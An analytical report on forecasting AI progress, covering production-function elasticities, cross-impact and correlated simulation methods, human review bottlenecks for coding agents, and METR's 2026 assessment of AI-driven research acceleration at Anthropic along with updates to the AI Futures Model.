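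Agents now compete with experiments for chips. Epoch AI finds that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month. A hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers who each use $2,400 of agent time a day would use $600 million of it a year. If the company spends $40 billion a year on compute, a third of it on experiments, its agent use equals 4.5% of the experiment budget. With monthly doublings, it would equal the whole budget in four and a half months. These figures use list prices, which exaggerate the company's real costs, but if the true cost were a quarter as high, reaching that point would take only two months longer.

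The monthly doubling therefore has to end in the first half of 2027. After that, the company must choose between more agents writing code and more chips to test their code.

### From capability to finished work

The brakes described so far limit how capable agents become. Others limit how much finished work people get from them. Forecasters should date the two kinds separately, because an agent can pass a benchmark long before it changes a company's output.

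Agents that are unreliable on long tasks take up human attention. OpenAI found that people stepped in during more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Suppose that half the tasks need a 15-minute intervention and that checking each result takes 45 minutes. One person could then handle about nine tasks in an eight-hour day, ignoring failures. If the agents never needed help, the number would rise only to between ten and eleven, because checking takes most of the time.

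*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
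|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline, but not all of the increase was due to AI. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a 46% gain. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14% to 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The company put no limit on AI use, so He and colleagues treat the results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. The gain was 44% in newer code and a statistically insignificant 12% in code from before 2022.

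Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so they reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 68 / 89). They commented on about 1.7 times as many. If the company had kept its old rate of human review, and reviewers had done the same amount of work, total output would have stopped at 2.4 times the baseline. The company exceeded that limit by relying on automated review. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, though that measure misses many defects.

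The gains shrink further before they reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Coding activity, measured in saved changes, rose 40% with tools that complete a line of code, 140% once developers also used interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But according to MIT Sloan, developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total use didn't increase.

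Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. At zero, neither could replace the other at all, so a value this low implies that extra code adds little without more human work. App usage may instead be flat because people have limited time for apps. In either case, a scenario that assumes a 180% rise in coding produces a 180% rise in useful software would be badly wrong.

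Adoption also takes time. In He and colleagues' study, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI. It kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times after three to six months and 2 times after nine. If a company's staff take as long to learn a new kind of agent, an agent released in June 2028 won't double their output until March 2029, after the scenario ends. Staff who already work with agents may switch faster.

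## Combining drivers and brakes

Forecasters can add up separate estimates of delay only when the delays happen one after another. Suppose a company's new data centre opens six months late and the chips for it arrive four months late. The next training run starts six months late rather than ten, because the chips would have had to wait for the building anyway. If the company's staff then need nine months to learn to work with the resulting agent, that adds nine months to the delay.

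Drivers also affect one another. One can substitute for another, as synthetic data does for scarce text, or make another more useful, as coding agents do with chips. A missing input can also block the rest. For example, no number of agents can finish a training run without electricity. Forecasters use production functions to combine quantities, cross-impact analysis to combine events, and simulation to combine uncertainties.

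### Production functions

A production function is a formula for the output that a given set of inputs yields. For AI research, the inputs are usually research labour, whether human or AI, and compute for experiments. The most common version has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Y is research output, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each as a multiple of today's level. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, averages the results with equal weights, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which the earlier estimate put at 0.25 for AI and human effort in software. When σ is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, √(K × L).

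The table shows research output when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no ceiling |

An elasticity of 0.5 describes a team that spends half its time thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments. If agents make the thinking and coding ten times faster, each project takes 55% as long, so the team finishes 1.8 times as many. Even instant thinking and coding would only double the pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a training method with two necessary parts. If AI can improve only one of them, progress speeds up briefly, then stalls once the other part accounts for nearly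 all the cost.

Compute also grows in a two-year scenario. In the next table, research labour grows 100-fold, while compute grows either 10-fold or, if chips are in short supply, 5-fold.

| Elasticity | Output, compute 10-fold | Output, compute 5-fold | Loss from the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 9.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 32 | 22 | 29% |
| 2 | 43 | 37 | 14% |

The same shortage cuts output by almost half in the top row and by a seventh in the bottom row. A forecaster who subtracts a fixed percentage for scarce chips is therefore assuming a particular elasticity, probably without noticing.

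### The disputed elasticity of AI research

Nobody has measured this elasticity well. Epoch AI borrowed a value of 0.7 from American manufacturing, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If compute and labor are weighted equally, that value limits research to about 6 times today's pace at fixed compute, no matter how many AI researchers a company has. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the limit between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

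Forethought, a research group, doubts that these values apply to AI. The underlying data typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. The data also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. Studies of longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Forethought also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, since unlimited researchers could shrink experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software. It settles on an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 and argues that differences within this range matter little until labour has grown enormously. But in the first table above, the results for 0.83 and 1 already differ by a factor of three when labour is multiplied by 1,000.

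In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, cost-minimising companies raise their compute per researcher by σ%, so a higher σ means that compute can more easily replace labour. The estimate was 2.58, so the two looked like good substitutes.

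Because larger models may need larger experiments, the pair then tried a second version that replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest training runs. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. With equal weights, ten times the labour would raise research output 4.6-fold under the first estimate and not at all under the second.

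Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For lack of data, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to show what happens when that number changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for 2024, in which OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio 27 times as high. A constant error wouldn't affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the years would. The first version is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, its elasticity fell from above 1 (2.58) to below it (0.89).

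Extreme cases offer a rough check on the elasticity. With equal weights, an elasticity of 2.58 implies that a company with no experiment compute would still do about a third of its current research. An elasticity of 0 implies that adding a million brilliant researchers wouldn't help. Values slightly below 1 avoid both implausible results, which gives some support to Forethought's range, though the formula may not hold that far from the data.

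Historical data are harder to interpret. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* noted that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by only three or four. If the two had been in balance in 2012, compute would now be so plentiful that extra labour would speed up progress almost proportionally. With a low elasticity of substitution, compute can be the bottleneck today only if it was a far tighter one then. Counting large experiments instead of raw compute avoids this problem, because training runs have grown too. But Forethought points out that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, apparently without slowing algorithmic progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that compute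 and software improved together, so some of the past gains attributed to software may have been possible only because compute grew.

The equal weights are another assumption. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that leading companies spend between 59% and 75% of their research money on compute. If compute gets a weight of two thirds and the elasticity is 1, ten times the labour yields 2.2 times the output, compared with 3.2 times under equal weights. Forecasters also have to check which inputs an elasticity refers to. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a value between 0 and 1, but that value applies to different research tasks rather than to labour and compute. The paper also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments.

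Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence inconclusive and suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But a doubling is too small a change to reveal much. With equal weights, twice the labour yields 1.33 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.46 times at an elasticity of 2, and few managers could reliably tell those apart. With ten times the labour, the figures would be 1.8 and 4.3, but no manager has seen such an increase. Until better data exist, forecasters should work out each scenario with at least two elasticities, one well below 1 and one close to it.

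### Cross-impact analysis

Production functions suit inputs that change gradually. A funding crisis or a technical breakthrough either happens or doesn't. In 1968 Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward published a method for such events, called cross-impact analysis:

1. List the events and give each an initial probability.
2. For every pair, judge how the occurrence of one event would change the probability of the other.
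3. Pick an event at random, decide by chance whether it occurs, and adjust the probabilities of the others. Continue until every event is settled.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often each event and each combination occurs.

Take two events with invented probabilities. B is a sharp cut in funding for AI data centres in 2027, with a probability of 0.4. A is that the largest training run of 2028 falls far below trend. Its probability is 0.6 if funding is cut and 0.2 if it isn't. Then

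P(A) = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36

P(A and B) = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

A forecaster who treated the events as independent would multiply 0.36 by 0.4 and get only 0.14 for the chance that both happen. The forecaster's estimate of the chance that neither happens would also be too low, at 0.38 instead of 0.48. Assuming independence therefore makes scenarios in which everything goes well or everything goes badly look less likely than they are, and mixed ones look more likely.

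These judgements also limit what else the forecaster can consistently believe. The probability of A has to lie between 0.2 and 0.6, whatever the chance of a funding cut. If the training run turns out small, the probability that funding was cut is 0.24 / 0.36, or about 0.67. An expert who puts this probability at 0.3 has contradicted an earlier answer and needs to revise at least one of their answers.

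The number of judgements grows quickly with the number of events. Ten events require 90 judgements, one for the effect of each event on each of the others, and experts rarely have data for any of them. Judging events in pairs also misses effects that occur only when two events combine to affect a third. For example, a developer may cope with losing either of its two chip suppliers but not both.

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balance method, published in 2006, uses scores instead of probabilities. Each factor has a few possible states, and experts score how strongly each state promotes or hinders the states of the other factors, typically from −3 to +3. Suppose a draft scenario combines ample funding, fast growth in chip supply and weak revenue. Weak revenue scores −3 for ample funding and +3 for tight funding. Fast chip growth uses up cash, so it scores −1 for ample funding and +1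 for tight. The totals are −4 for ample funding and +4 for tight, so the scenario is inconsistent. With strong revenue, which scores +3 for ample funding and −3 for tight, the totals become +2 and −2, and ample funding fits. A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other state has a higher total than the chosen one. A computer can check all combinations.

The method finds contradictions that a persuasive story can hide, and experts often find it easier to give scores than conditional probabilities. But adding the scores treats one strong influence, by convention, as equal to three weak ones. The method also doesn't show how likely a consistent scenario is.

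The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a simpler check for its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025). It chose nine yes-or-no factors that were as causally independent as possible, such as automated AI research and a binding international safety agreement. These allow 512 combinations. The centre then ruled out pairs and triplets of factor values that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The four exclusions it lists leave 210 combinations, which it narrowed down and grouped into about ten scenarios.

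Some of these exclusions have little to do with consistency. The centre dropped every world in which AI research isn't automated and nobody knows how to reliably align highly capable AI with its developers' goals, because alignment seemed less urgent there. That combination described the actual world when the centre finished in April 2025. Leaving it out is reasonable for a policy exercise, but a forecaster who wants to assign probabilities later also needs to keep the combinations that seem less urgent.

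### Simulation with correlated inputs

The AI Futures Model uses Monte Carlo simulation, which carries the uncertainty in every input through to the result. Each run draws a new value for every input. After 10,000 runs, the 1,000th and 9,000th results, sorted from lowest to highest, mark the ends of the 80% range.

The draws have to reflect how the inputs move together. To give two inputs a correlation of c, draw two independent random numbers, z₁ and e, from a standard normal distribution and calculate

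z₂ = c × z₁ + √(1 − c²) × e

The forecaster then uses z₁ to set one input and z₂ to set the other. At a correlation of 0 the inputs vary independently, and at 1 a high value of one always comes with a high value of the other.

For example, suppose that over two years training compute grows 25-fold (80% range 10 to 61) and algorithmic efficiency grows 9-fold (80% range 3.7 to 22). The medians multiply to 225, matching the earlier estimate of growth in effective compute. The ranges are illustrative.

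| Correlation | 80% range for effective compute | Chance of more than 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 to 790 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 46 to 1,100 | 11% |
| 1 | 38 to 1,300 | 14% |

Assuming independence makes the range too narrow because a low draw for one driver is often paired with a high draw for the other, and the two partly cancel out. But the same investment funds both chips and researchers, and some algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs, so both drivers can easily fall short together. The median is 225 in every row, so checking only the central forecast won't reveal the mistake.

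Small correlations matter more when there are many inputs. With ten equally uncertain drivers and a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, the range on a logarithmic scale is 1.9 times as wide as it would be if the drivers were independent.

Treating the drivers as independent can also make a range too wide. In the LLaMA estimates, faster algorithmic progress came with a smaller gain from compute. Independent draws would sometimes combine high values of both, though no LLaMA generation had that combination.

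Forecasters rarely have enough data to estimate correlations, so simulating the common cause is often better. They can first draw a level of investment, then use it to set both the number of chips and the number of researchers. A critic can then dispute how strongly money affects each, which is easier than arguing about a correlation of 0.6.

### appliedAI Institute's four drivers

appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, written for European decision-makers with evidence up to February 2026, shows how a published forecast handles interactions. It gives three projections for the following 36 months: a plateau at 5%, continued pace at 50% and acceleration at 45%. They depend on four drivers, namely new architectures and training methods, the autonomy of agents, the automation of AI research and software engineering, and robotics.

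The institute states that the drivers aren't independent and lists seven links between them. For example, faster software development speeds up work on agents, and agents that plan better make robots more capable. All seven links are reinforcing, so they can explain why progress might accelerate but not what would stop it. The institute doesn't specify how strong each link is or how long it takes to have an effect. It also leaves out competition for chips between agents and experiments, because it treats compute and energy as background conditions that affect the three projections similarly.

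Readers also can't recalculate how the interactions affect the probabilities. The institute combines the drivers by "structured judgment" with roughly equal weights, though it calls the automation of research the "swing factor" between continued pace and acceleration.

Its reasoning about the plateau conflicts with its account of how the drivers are linked. It says that in a plateau, constraints in one area limit progress in all of them. Yet it justifies the 5% partly by arguing that all four drivers would have to stall at once, as if the stalls were independent.

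A shared shock can make it much more likely that all four drivers stall, as an example with invented numbers shows. If each driver has a 30% chance of stalling and they are independent, the probability that all four stall is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a shared shock, such as a collapse in funding, that gives each driver a 90% chance of stalling. To keep each driver's overall chance at 30%, its chance of stalling without a shock must be about 23%. The probability that all four stall is then about 7%. The institute names an external shock as the only plausible route to a plateau, so its 5% may be reasonable, but it gives no probability for such a shock.

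### Tests for a bad combination

A forecaster can find double counting by deleting one piece of evidence and marking every part of the forecast that would change. appliedAI Institute's analysis uses Anthropic's report that its coding tool writes about 90% of the company's code as evidence that research is being automated, that the drivers reinforce one another, that progress will not plateau and that it will accelerate. A score of 79% on one coding benchmark supports two drivers, so a flaw in that benchmark would weaken the case for both. Brakes can also be counted twice, for example when a forecaster lowers the growth rate of compute because of a chip shortage and then adds a delay for late chips.

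Forecasters can also vary each judged number across its plausible range while holding the rest fixed. In the funding example, if the probability of a small training run following a funding cut is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the chance of both events falls from 0.24 to 0.16, which is still high enough to justify a scenario. But with 100 times the research labour and fixed compute, changing the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 raises output from 2 times today's level to 30 times. When a single number matters that much, the forecaster should publish both results and state the assumption behind each, because an average would represent neither view.

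The combined drivers and brakes should also reproduce recent progress. The record ECI score rose by about 30 points in the two years after February 2024. Suppose a forecasting model is given the actual growth in chips and staff over those years. If it produces a rise of only 10 points, its brakes are probably too strong, or it counts one of them twice. If it produces 60, it is missing a brake or treats overlapping drivers as independent gains.

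## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

In the production functions above, the forecaster sets how much research labour a company will have. That no longer works once AI does part of the research, because labour then depends on AI capability, which the forecast is supposed to predict. The model therefore has to move forward in small steps, using each month's AI to calculate how much research gets done the following month.

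### The feedback loop and when it sustains itself

For a coding agent, one turn of the loop looks like this:

1. The agent writes and debugs code for experiments, so researchers can test more ideas.
2. Some of those ideas make training more efficient.
3. The company uses them to train a more capable agent on the same chips.
4. The new agent takes over more of the research.

AI can help build better AI for years without progress getting any faster. Companies tend to find the easier improvements first, so each one takes more research than the last. Progress accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research enough to more than offset the extra work the next one requires.

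We can put this in numbers by measuring gains in doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If a doubling makes research s times as fast, and the next doubling needs h times as much research, then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × h / s

The table assumes that h is 1.8 and that the first doubling takes six months. Both values are illustrative.

| Research speed-up from each doubling (s) | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
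|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from AI) | 63 months | 134 months |
| 1.3 | 22 months | 64 months |
| 1.8 | 6 months | 30 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 25 months |

The doublings get shorter only in the last row. In the second row, AI cuts the total from 134 months to 64, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before. Evidence that AI speeds up research therefore doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Accelerating progress doesn't show it either, because a company can also speed up progress by hiring people and buying chips.

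Economists usually express h through r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles, with h = 2^(1/r). If AI does all the research and the amount it does is proportional to its efficiency, s is 2 and the condition becomes r > 1.

The loop can also matter long before AI does all the research. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models couldn't automate research in any domain. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully.

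### Why overall progress speeds up least

A claim that AI makes a company ten times faster could refer to its coding, all its research labour or its overall progress. If AI makes coding ten times as fast at a company whose researchers spend 40% of their time coding, each project takes 64% as long (0.6 + 0.4/10), so research labour becomes about 1.6 times as productive.

The company has no extra chips for experiments, so with equal weights and an elasticity of 1, its algorithms improve only 1.25 times as fast. About half of its growth in capability comes from larger training runs, which the agents don't speed up, so overall progress is only about 1.1 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.25). The gain fades if labour stops growing, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

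Surveys therefore need to specify which speed they measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a measure for research labour called "serial labor acceleration". A value of 4 means that AI helps the company as much as if its technical staff worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. According to the piece, it is very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level with Mythos.

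AI can increase the speed of even one person's work more than its value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. On a question worded the same way for each date, participants put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

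Output counts are harder to convert into gains in research output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output. Finished code reflects more than coding speed, because somebody also had to decide what the code should do. But Kwa's result assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If agents use twice as many lines for the same job, eight times as much code is only four times as much work. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

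### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model simulates the whole loop. Its inputs are the growth of training compute, experiment compute and the human research workforce, along with judgements about how capability depends on them. Each step of the simulation then goes through the following stages:

1. **Coding automation.** As effective compute rises, AI takes over a larger share of coding work, and the company's total coding labour grows.
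2. **Experiments.** Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. Each is of limited use without the other.
3. **Research taste.** This is the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable.
4. **Software progress.** The research adds to everything done so far and makes algorithms more efficient, with diminishing returns.
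5. **Effective compute.** The model multiplies the new efficiency by training compute, and the result determines how capable the AI is in the next step.

Taste matters so much in this model because it doesn't depend on having more chips. For example, a company with fixed experiment compute and an elasticity of 0.5 runs about 1.8 times as many experiments when it has ten times the coding labour. If better taste also makes each experiment 1.5 times as valuable, research output rises to 2.7 times the original level. Another tenfold increase in coding labour would raise output to only 3.0 times the original level, while doubling the value of each experiment would raise it to 5.5 times.

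This is why the model separates the Automated Coder from a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company has reached SAR when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Reaching SAR requires good research taste as well as fast coding. Once compute for experiments limits progress, the loop can sustain itself only if taste improves quickly enough. If h is 1.8 and the supply of chips stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency would have to make experiments at least 1.8 times as valuable.

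Choosing which experiments to run is the stage that matters most, and it is among the hardest to measure. Researchers can count merged code and chips, but they often learn whether an experiment was worth running only afterwards, and they rarely learn what a rejected one would have shown. Small errors in the assumed growth of research taste, the skill of choosing experiments well, can move the forecast date of SAR by years.

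The simulation produces dates for milestones and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress at each point in time. Forecasters can check the speedup estimates against evidence before any milestone arrives.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published in 2023 with the funder Open Philanthropy, covers more of the economy than the AI Futures Model. In it, as AI automates more tasks, investors put more money into chips and research, and AI also helps design better chips. Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them, and his median estimate was about three years. The AI Futures Model represents the work inside an AI company in more detail, especially research taste, while Davidson's model is better suited to studying how investment responds to more capable AI. Over two years, chip supply depends mostly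 on existing orders and factories, so a two-year scenario has a more urgent need to model the feedback loop in which AI speeds up software progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside evidence on AI speeding up AI research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, internal surveys, and estimates of algorithmic progress, and they held about 15 interviews.

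The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR compares progress over the past year to progress over the previous two years combined. Three models that Anthropic hadn't released contributed to the estimate. The company finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

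The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR has two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Only the first explanation would lower the estimate for Anthropic.

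METR guessed, without giving a confidence interval, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff had described large gains from AI assistance, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause of the acceleration.

One way to apply it is to split the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and everything else by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The two factors multiply to 2. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

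| Total acceleration | AI's contribution if it accounts for half | AI's contribution if it accounts for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (low end of METR's range) | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 1.4× (all developers included) | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| 2× (METR's central estimate) | 1.4× | 1.7× |
| 3× (high end of METR's range) | 1.7× | 2.4× |

In the earlier example, overall progress becomes 1.7 times as fast only if algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast, which takes 5.8 times the research labour. As Lifland and colleagues emphasise, a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is a much larger effect than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity. Half of the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls would be enough, and they had reported about that much with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But if their work had only doubled in value, as METR's survey participants reported of their own work in March,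 overall progress in the example would be just 1.2 times as fast.

If the elasticity is 0.5, extra labour alone can't produce a contribution of 1.7. Algorithmic progress at fixed compute could at most double, which would raise overall progress to only 1.5 times its old pace. If METR is right, either labour can replace compute more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or AI is already helping people choose better experiments.

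### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the full report, which was about 100 pages long. METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Its team disagreed about how to interpret the data, and the central estimate is the view of most of those who worked on the project.

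METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. These disclosures make deliberate bias less likely, but they don't supply the missing numbers.

Anthropic's public statements had already left out some of its uncertainty. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from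 Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Forecasters would need that analysis to separate AI's contribution from the growth of staff, experiments and data, and to show how each changed over time.

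### Could something else explain the acceleration?

More money is the main alternative explanation. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Companies with revenue growing that fast can hire more researchers, buy more training data and run more experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in these other inputs.

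If half of capability growth comes from algorithms, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Without AI, Anthropic would therefore have needed about three times the research input that its earlier trend implied. METR similarly says that, given diminishing returns, a large acceleration would be surprising without a remarkable increase in other inputs. Spending could easily explain part of the acceleration, but is less convincing as an explanation for all of it.

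The baseline is also uncertain. METR compares against Anthropic's growth before October 2025, which it acknowledges may have been unusually slow. A company that has fallen behind can grow quickly by adopting methods its rivals already use. If Anthropic did this, its growth should slow once it catches up, and a 2028 forecast that assumes the faster pace will continue would be much too high.

Evidence from other companies is weaker. Neither Google's report nor OpenAI's capability index suggests a doubling. However, outsiders don't know which unreleased models these companies have, and Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's acceleration wasn't clear from its public models alone either.

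The largest gap in the evidence comes from the kind of work that the index measures. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and Anthropic's benchmarks for these are increasingly saturated. Choosing a research direction is a different kind of task. METR found that AI couldn't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". A model could therefore improve twice as fast at programming problems while its research taste improved at the old rate, in which case the Automated Coder would arrive early and SAR much later.

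Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September that they didn't think the feedback loops were strong enough yet to sustain themselves. METR's report is consistent with this, because AI can double the pace of progress even if the difficulty of each further gain grows faster than AI improves. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived.

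METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further by the end of the assessment, and the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in practical use. A scenario writer should therefore use at least two values for AI's current contribution, such as 1.3 and 1.7 from the table.

### Filtering the simulation

Lifland and colleagues used METR's report to update the AI Futures Model without changing its equations or the ranges of its inputs. They kept only the simulated paths in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, then checked when SAR arrived in those paths.

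The median was February 2027. Few paths passed the filter, since even Kokotajlo's August forecast had put the probability of such a speed-up below 4%. In the paths that passed, AI typically had unusually good research taste, which in the median case matched a median researcher's by September 2026. These paths also had AI automating more of the research as it improved, so progress kept accelerating.

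The group then added a second condition, that AI's contribution had been 1.2 times in May 2026, and SAR moved later because the filter had also been keeping paths that started much lower and rose more steeply. In a simplified calculation, the gain is the speed-up minus one, as with coding uplift. With both conditions, the gain grew from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, which is 1.8 doublings in six months, or one every 3.3 months. The next table compares when this path and a steeper one starting at 1.05 would reach a speed-up of 5. Both the 1.05 and the threshold of 5 are invented for illustration.

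| Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Speed-up reaches 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.7 | 1.6 months | March 2027 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months | July 2027 |

Both paths match METR's estimate for November exactly. A forecaster can learn very little about how steep a path is from a single measurement of where it is, so one more past measurement can matter as much as a better estimate of the present.

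The group also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the extra uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software progress alone can sustain the loop | during 2027 |

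Davidson's toy model is separate from his 2023 takeoff model. The three extrapolations of taste, automation and self-reported uplift leave out any further acceleration from AI, so their dates are too late if the feedback loop is strong. On the other hand, staff may exaggerate their uplift. The dates also aren't independent, because several methods rely on Anthropic's own data or on METR's interpretation of it. All the forecasters in the group ended up expecting SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

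Filtering has a weakness that matters a great deal here, because it treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. A more careful method gives each path a weight that depends on how well it explains the measurement:

weight after the report ∝ weight before × probability of METR's result if the path is right

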